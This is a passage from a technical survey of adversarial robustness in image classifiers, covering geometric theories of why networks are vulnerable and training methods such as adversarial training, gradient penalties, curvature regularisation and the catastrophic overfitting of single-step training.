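The number of dimensions does not by itself determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging digits by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, after allowing for the longer ℓ2 distances in a larger image. Adversarially trained networks were consistent with this, but ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, which suggests a weakness in ordinary training. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have about as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images,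 yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than those trained on the digits, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which make its classes less concentrated.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption. They supposed that a generator turns d random numbers from a normal distribution into an image, and that moving these inputs by a distance r changes the image by at most L·r. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose classification changes within a distance η is at least

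1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their typical length matches that of the generator's inputs, about √d, then 2L is small compared with that length when d is large and the generator is smooth.

To apply the theorem to CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 inputs. The table shows the perturbation size, as a percentage of an image's typical length, that is enough to change the answer for a quarter of the images.

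| Allowed perturbations | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary WideResNet | Adversarially trained WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to other images from the generator | 10 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

When any perturbation is allowed, the limit is 500 times the ordinary network's figure and 50 times the adversarially trained network's, so unavoidable limits of this kind explain very little of the measured vulnerability.

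Both theorems also count any change in the predicted class, even when the new prediction is correct. A perfect classifier must change its prediction somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, and a perturbed image beyond that point may actually show a dog. The theorem about concentric spheres avoids this problem because the true class stays fixed, but it does not apply when the error rate is zero.

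Fawzi and colleagues argue that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many inputs, because images from such a generator would leave people vulnerable too. Their limit for a generator with 100 inputs is loose enough to allow robust human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify attacked CIFAR-10 images much more accurately than the best network does, which also gives no sign that geometry prevents networks from doing better. However, those perturbations weren't designed to fool people.

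### Errors in random noise

Real networks do make errors on noisy images, and these errors can be used to predict the distance to the decision boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered an image with a flat decision boundary at distance r. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel value also has standard deviation σ along the line perpendicular to the boundary. The noise crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ). If this probability is μ, then

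r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the original image. The noise typically has length σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A network that fails on only 1% of noisy copies of the larger image therefore has an error about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. This calculation uses the √d rule for random noise to work out the distance from the error rate.

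Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted relationship. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its boundaries were farther away than predicted.

The formula can fail for an individual image. On one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to that class. A targeted attack reached the class at a distance of 0.19, but an untargeted attack found an error at 0.024. An adversarially trained MNIST network was another exception, as it was more robust to small perturbations but no more robust to noise.

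One version of the rule holds for a boundary of any shape if we measure distance from the noisy copies instead of the original image. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise. Training on noisy images doesn't remove these errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

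### How much data robustness needs

That gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the network needed more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this with two classes that follow normal distributions in d dimensions. Their averages are opposite vectors of length √d, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). One training example is then enough for a clean error rate of 1%. Robustness to an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε takes about

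n ≈ ε²√d

examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

Suppose each input has d = 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses a single training example as its weights gives new examples an average score of about 10,000 towards the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.5 can move the score by about 20,000, which is enough to reverse nearly every answer. Averaging 25 examples removes most of the noise from the weights, and the attacker can move the score by only about 5,800.

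The lower limit on n holds for every learning algorithm, but it depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every value is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to −1 or +1 before classification removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough. This may be why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or white.

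On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted nearly all of its perturbed training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so its failure to generalise appeared mainly under attack. Extra training images have since raised robust accuracy considerably, as this account predicts. But photographs don't follow the simple distributions in the theorem, so its formula can't be used to calculate how many images would be enough.

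### How large a network must be

A network with n parameters can usually fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take about d times as many. If a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

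√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and how closely the network fits. A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore requires about nd parameters.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single smooth function fits n random labels. When the dimension d is high, such a function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so this chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L².

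The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't extremely large.
- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of distributions, on which smooth functions stay close to their average.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits part of it.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data that don't meet the second condition. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid the third condition by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

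For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust networks would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. They called the estimate speculative because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions the photographs effectively have. On CIFAR-10, size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. With 50,000 images and 3,072 values per image, nd is about 154 million, and a WideResNet-70-16 already has 267 million parameters. Even so, one adversarially trained without extra data had only 57.14% robust accuracy.

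The formula omits constants, so this comparison is rough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, so its guarantee is much weaker than the simple formula suggests. The law also concerns the steepest point anywhere in the input space, so a network could be steep far from all images and still be robust near them.

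### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed that a decision boundary can separate two classes well and still run close to the images in both. Images hardly vary in some directions. Tilting the boundary towards such a direction barely changes how it classifies real images but brings it much closer to them.

In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of points, but it reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 for a point that lies 1 unit from the untilted boundary. By the same formula, a tilt of 89 degrees changes the classification of 1.8% of points and brings the boundary within 0.02 of that point.

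They measured the tilt against the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Some tilt can improve accuracy, because a direction with little variation may still help separate the classes, but any tilt beyond that is avoidable. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights kept the tilt small, while a weak one let the boundary overfit the training data and made the classifier much more vulnerable.

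The digits that Gilmer and colleagues examined show that real data allow this. A flat boundary across a direction of low variance lay at an average distance of 0.084 from the images but cut off only 0.01% of them. However, the mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers, and no one has shown that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks stay closer to the set of natural images.

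Overfitting can't be the whole explanation either. In the wrong-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned real information about the classes from adversarial perturbations. The perturbations would carry this information if the decision boundary tilted towards useful directions in which the data vary little, but not if the tilt only fitted quirks of the training data. Such directions closely resemble non-robust features.

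### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the geometric picture to curved boundaries. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In their model, the decision boundary first moves close to the whole manifold during training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

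An attacker therefore needs only a short step off the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is almost perpendicular to the directions in which real images differ. Under this model, adversarial training works by deepening the dimples.

Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance between CIFAR-10 test images and the decision boundary while training a ResNet-50. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as expected from the two phases, though it was already small at the start. They also used a compression network to approximate the manifold and split perturbations into a part along it and a part off it. In their examples, the part off the manifold was almost enough to change the network's answer by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the answer but made changes a person could interpret,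 such as colouring a plane's runway blue when the aim was to turn the image into a ship.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most directions lead off the manifold. If the manifold has one hundredth as many dimensions as the image, even a random perturbation has only about 10% of its length along the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues' table is more informative. On the ordinary WideResNet, restricting the perturbed images to ones that the generator could produce made the perturbation needed to change the classification about 30 times as large. But it was still less than 1% of an image's length, so leaving the manifold explains only part of the vulnerability.

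Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet explain why attacks transfer between networks. In the model's explanation of the wrong-label experiment, the perturbations shift all the images across the boundary, and a new network trained on those images ends up with nearly the same boundary as the old one. Nakkiran's perturbations are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they also moved images across the boundary, but a new network trained on those images learned almost nothing about the true classes.

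If adversarial perturbations succeed because they move inputs off the manifold, moving the inputs back should in principle defend against them. Fawzi and colleagues proved that when each input is first replaced with the nearest image from the generator, a classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as it is to those that stay within the generator's images. In practice, stronger attacks broke early defences that used similar networks to clean images.

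### Whether vulnerability is inevitable

The accounts differ in what would make vulnerability unavoidable and in what could remove it.

| Account | Vulnerability is unavoidable if | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | the classifier makes even rare errors | Enough data and a suitable network |
| Classes in the pixel cube | classes are spread widely through the cube | Nothing, for such classes |
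| Smooth generator | images come from a smooth generator with many inputs | Nothing, for such images |
| Noise relation | errors in noise remain and the boundary is nearly flat | Fewer errors in noise |
| Data requirement | there are too few examples | More data, or rounding if the data are binary |
| Model-size requirement | a small network fits noisy labels | More parameters, or stopping training earlier |
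| Boundary tilting | the most accurate boundary must tilt | Stronger penalties on large weights, for avoidable tilt |
| Dimpled manifold | no such condition is known | Deeper dimples, from adversarial training |

In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) separates two questions that these accounts often combine: how much of the data lies within a given distance of the decision boundary, and whether a particular attack can reach that boundary. The difference matters because gradient masking can stop an attack without moving the boundary. The theory gives researchers common terms for both questions, but Huang describes its scope as structural, and it doesn't settle whether vulnerability is inevitable.

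Shafahi and colleagues called that question "ill-posed", because every classification problem has some limit that depends on the data, the norm and the attacker. Nobody knows this limit for photographs. Some images seem to change class under perturbations no larger than the standard CIFAR-10 size, so perfect robust accuracy is probably impossible there. But existing networks are so far below the proved limits on robustness that most of their vulnerability seems to result from data and training.

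## What near-linearity implies for training

If much of a network's vulnerability comes from training, changing what training minimises may reduce it. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the original images. Where a network is nearly linear, one gradient is enough to estimate the loss on the worst perturbed version of an image, so training can minimise that loss instead.

### The exact case of logistic regression

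Logistic regression needs no estimate. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, its margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ for every image, so training on the worst case minimises

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁])).

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), a theoretical study of linear classifiers, calls the quantity in square brackets the robust margin.

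The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside the loss, so it fades once an example is safely classified. The table shows this for ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ = 20 and λ = 0.1. The "pull" is how fast the training objective falls as ‖w‖₁ shrinks while the clean margin stays fixed.

| Clean margin | Robust margin | Loss on the worst perturbation | Pull, adversarial training | Pull, weight decay |
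|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The penalty fades only if the classifier can reach large margins. A model too simple to fit the data never reaches them, so adversarial training makes its fit even worse.

The two methods also treat the size of the weights differently. Doubling w and b doubles both the clean margin and ε‖w‖₁, so any positive robust margin doubles too, and the loss falls. Adversarial training therefore favours weights whose ‖w‖₁ is small relative to the margins they produce, even if the weights themselves are large. That ratio determines whether a linear classifier is vulnerable.

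Weight decay overestimates the damage that adversarial perturbations can do to larger models. With ten classes, it penalises each class's weights as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each class, and with several layers the overestimate is even larger. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits by adversarially training a maxout network with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training images. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit.

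### Gradient penalties

For a network, the straight-line approximation puts the loss under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation at about

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁,

where the ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of ℓ∞. Training can minimise this sum directly, which is called a gradient penalty. The idea is older than adversarial examples. In 1991, Drucker and LeCun penalised the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation, because the computer has to differentiate a gradient that it has already computed by backpropagation.

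Training on single-step perturbations is nearly the same as penalizing the size of the loss gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on its FGSM version. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that this average is, to a first approximation, L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖₁. The training cut the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of ±ε left the error at 86.2%, as expected, since random changes don't raise an approximately linear loss on average. The 17.9% probably understates the network's vulnerability, because the test used the same single-step attack as the training.

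Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence by training small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, single-step perturbations and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. All three gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 brightness steps, where a linear approximation is most likely to be accurate.

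For larger perturbations, the evidence for gradient penalties was mixed for years. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) replaced the second backpropagation with a finite-difference estimate from the loss, which takes less computation, and trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, then found that the choice of neuron was a large part of the problem. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with ReLU and two of its smooth relatives, GeLU and SiLU, and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. The figures are percentages.

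| Neuron | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Backpropagation doesn't account for these jumps, so it is a poor guide to shrinking the input gradient. With smooth neurons, a network trained without perturbed images came within three points of one trained on them.

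On a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, the penalty gave 77.78% clean and 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 77.20% and 56.12% for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch. The gap in robust accuracy was only 0.42 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 1.18 points at 2/255, so the penalty falls behind mainly at larger budgets.

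### Where the straight line fails

A gradient penalty controls the slope at the image but not what happens farther away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much the difference matters. Let c be the rise in the loss needed to change the answer, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient and ν the loss's greatest curvature, meaning how fast the slope increases along the most sharply curved direction. If these describe the loss well near the image, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is at least

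(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

The distance equals this value when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. As ν approaches zero, the formula becomes c/‖g‖, the straight-line estimate. The table gives the distance for c = 1.

| Slope at the image | No curvature | Curvature 2 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Cutting the slope tenfold moves the boundary ten times as far away if the loss is linear, but only about 1.2 times as far if the curvature is 10. Removing the curvature helps far more when the slope is already small.

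A tiny gradient can be a sign of gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD. The attack failed on about 25 of 10,000 images, where the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on all the images where PGD had failed.

### The min-max formulation

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the straight-line formula and stated the goal directly. Training should choose the weights θ that minimise

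E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD from a random start to find a perturbation with a high loss for each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as fixed.
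3. Update the weights, and repeat with the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed in step 2, even though the attacker would respond to the new weights. At the worst perturbation, a slight change to δ can't raise the loss, so the attacker's response to a tiny change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

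The argument depends on a good inner search. Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found many separate peaks, nearly all with similar losses. One run per image is therefore usually enough if it takes enough steps to get near a peak. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they used seven steps of 2/255 and reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

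In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) varied the number of steps for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. They tested it at 8/255 with a stronger attack that targeted each wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 0 | 0 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

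When training used only one or two search steps, the network learned to curve the loss surface so that the search ended at a harmless point. Four steps were enough to prevent this, and further steps made almost no difference.

Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. This kind of training also needs a large network. When Madry and colleagues trained very small networks to classify digits under PGD attack, some ended up giving every image the same label, although they had been accurate with ordinary training.

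### Training for a straighter loss

If short searches fail because the loss surface bends, a penalty on bending should make them work. Qin and colleagues measured the bending as the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction within the budget:

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

γ was around 10 in the networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. A perturbation can raise the loss by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, so Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation, adds both terms to the clean loss. It still has to search for the perturbation with the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation, but that search can be short. With a penalty on γ alone and a two-step search, a CIFAR-10 network reached 44.50% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training.

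Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature instead. Their method, CURE, takes a short step h in the direction z of the gradient's signs and adds a multiple of

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the loss. A straight loss has the same gradient at both points, so the penalty is zero. CURE checks only this one direction because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. It requires two backward passes per batch, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and they applied it for only 20 passes through the data, starting from an ordinary trained network.

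A more recent method uses the fact that cross-entropy can bend only so much as the logits change. If Δ is the change in the logits that a perturbation causes, You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, showed that the perturbed loss is at most

L + Δ·∇L + ¼‖Δ‖²,

where L and its gradient with respect to the logits are those of the clean image. They trained on this bound instead of on the perturbed loss itself. The last term penalises any large change in the logits, even one that has hardly affected the loss so far.

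The next table compares each method with adversarial training in the same study. Robust accuracy was measured with 20-step PGD for CURE, an untargeted attack on 1,000 images for the linearity method, and AutoAttack for the other two methods.

| Method | Network and test | Robust (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Cost compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Swin-B, ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 | 63% of the time per batch |
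| Local linearity | ResNet-152, ImageNet, 4/255 | 47.00 | 39.70 | 7 hours against 36 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.4 | 45.8 | 2 backward passes against about 10 |
| Quadratic bound | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.91 | 48.33 | 2.64 hours against 2.34 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the networks and attacks differ. Qin and colleagues compared four methods more fairly, using the same network (WideResNet-40-8) and their strongest attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 52.81% for local linearity, 50.53% for TRADES, 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE. When they switched from a weaker attack to this one, adversarial training lost 5.6 points and local linearity only 2.2, so weak attacks also overestimate robustness less when the loss is closer to linear.

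The quadratic bound still needs perturbations from an attack, so it improves other methods rather than replacing them. With poor perturbations it can lower robust accuracy, which fell from 43.34% to 38.48% when You and Lee combined the bound with a single-step method called FGSM-RS.

### The trial of less linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson, that if nearly linear parts make networks vulnerable, the remedy would be to use parts that are less linear and find better ways to train them. Their test case was the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a stored centre.

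RBF units give low confidence far from the data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to digit classifiers, the maxout network assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit in 98.35% of cases, softmax regression in 59.8%, and the RBF network in none. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the data, so a model's linear parts explain its confident answers to noise.

Adversarial perturbations stay close to the data, however, and the RBF network still got more than half of the digits wrong at ε = 0.25. An RBF unit also generalises poorly, because it barely responds to an input far from its centre, even one of the right class. Other designs with squared terms, like the deeper RBF networks, fit the training data poorly whenever they resisted perturbations.

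Later results cast doubt on whether less linear parts were the right goal. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary convolutional network on digits, and it misclassified only 10.7% of them at a larger budget of 0.3, under much stronger attacks. The network kept the parts that are easy to train. The difficulty was instead in the inner search, which made training slower.

Results from studies of individual neurons are more mixed. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, late in training, robust accuracy on new images fell less in networks with gently curved neurons. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness peaks at a moderate curvature. However, its explanation is based on how the loss curves as the weights change, so it provides little evidence about whether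 the loss should be linear around an image.

### Smaller gradients or less linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues answered the "too linear" hypothesis directly. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 further on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of its loss around CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in percent at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
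|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 0.2 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0 | 56.9 |

A one-step attack did almost as much damage to the robust network as a twenty-step attack, so the gradient at the image remained a good guide across the whole perturbation budget. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a loss that is roughly linear while a network is robust and strongly curved when single-step training collapses.

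The disagreement comes partly from the word "linear", which Goodfellow and colleagues applied mainly to a network's scores, while the later studies applied it to the loss. A network whose scores are perfectly linear can still have a strongly curved loss. Suppose a two-class linear network has a margin of 2.2, which gives a loss of 0.105. If a perturbation lowers the margin by 0.4, the loss rises to 0.153, close to the linear prediction of 0.145. If it lowers the margin by 4, the loss rises to 1.95, far above the predicted 0.50. Cross-entropy curves whenever the scores change a lot, so a network's loss can stay linear across the perturbation budget only if its scores change little.

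For this reason, a penalty on bending also reduces slopes. Qin and colleagues proved that, apart from an error term, |δ·∇L(x)| can't exceed √(2γ/p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.47. The success of their method and of CURE therefore doesn't establish Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion that straightness by itself makes a network robust.

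The value of γ also depends on scale. If every change in the loss became 40 times smaller, γ would too, although the loss would keep the same shape. This may explain why Szymkowiak and colleagues, who measured departures from linearity relative to the size of the response, found that adversarial training made a ResNet-50's predicted response about 40 times smaller but left its nearly linear range almost unchanged.

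The evidence for smaller gradients is more consistent. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 in an ordinary Swin-B and 37 in an adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, the average was 11 on images that withstood PGD and 76 on those that didn't. Penalising the gradient on clean images alone gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

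Size may not be the only property of the gradient that matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B so that its gradients followed the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy. However, this training may have shrunk the gradients indirectly.

The remedy therefore seems to be gradients that are smaller and stay small throughout the perturbation budget, which also requires low curvature. None of these results favours a less linear loss near the data. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that small changes add up when the loss is nearly linear, but reducing its gradient has worked much better than making it less linear.

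Gradients are harder to shrink around images the network has never seen. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Even with PGD training, they remained much larger on the test images.

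## Why cheap single-step training can suddenly fail

Adversarial training with one gradient step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, far less than multi-step training. But partway through training, a fairly robust network can lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single pass through the data. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

### Two ways to lower the single-step loss

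A single step along the sign of the gradient is sure to reach the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget. Training can make the loss nonlinear there, because every update changes the network being attacked. Suppose that before training, the loss on an image rises steadily along the attack direction. The table shows two networks that training could then produce.

| Network | Loss at the image | Loss after half a step | Loss after the full step |
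|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Smaller gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bent loss | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Single-step training uses only the last column, so it favours the bent loss over the smaller gradient. But a network with the bent loss is as vulnerable as before, and an attack that takes smaller steps can find the peak in the middle.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described this second solution in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found signs of it in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet against single-step attacks. A single-step attack computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, but the same attack computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. An attacker who knew the weights therefore did worse than one who didn't, which is a sign of gradient masking. The gradients were misleading rather than absent, since their average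 length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary Inception v3.

### The sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*, while trying to make single-step training work. Their main change was to start each attack from a random point within the budget. The table shows their CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, in percent. All the networks used the same techniques to speed up training.

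| Training attack | Clean | Under 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

They concluded that single-step training could be as effective as PGD training. But in their table, PGD training is 4.6 points better, though it takes almost six times as long.

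Wong and colleagues suspected that plain single-step training fails because the step changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network never sees smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) ruled this out by training with ten-step PGD and then pushing every change to the full ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

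They argued that the random start helps mainly by making perturbations shorter, since the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average perturbation is about as long as a plain step of 7/255, and training with that plain step gave almost the same robust accuracy. The random start also stopped working at a budget of 10/255. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a later method called N-FGSM prevented the collapse with larger perturbations, according to Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

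Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured how linear the loss was, using the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. In a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, three things happened at around the 23rd pass through the data:

- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%.
- Accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- The similarity between gradients fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

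The collapse occurred even in a network with only one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the problem could not be traced to particular filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse in their tests even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower. However, in a 2026 comparison at 16/255, all three GradAlign runs collapsed.

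### Following the weights through the collapse

To study this failure in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain single-step attacks at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of past weights. The table compares the last checkpoint before the failure with the next one.

| Measure, current weights | Before | 100 batches later |
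|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout, partly because the average changes slowly. The weights from 100 new batches make up only about 5% of it. In some other runs the average collapsed later, including all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs for which Pan could recover the data.

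More frequent measurements showed that the cosine between the attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so testing with a weak multi-step attack can miss the failure completely.

Pan then tested whether the training loss could have corrected the change. For 12 pairs of averaged weights w̄ and current weights w, Pan evaluated networks on the straight line between them,

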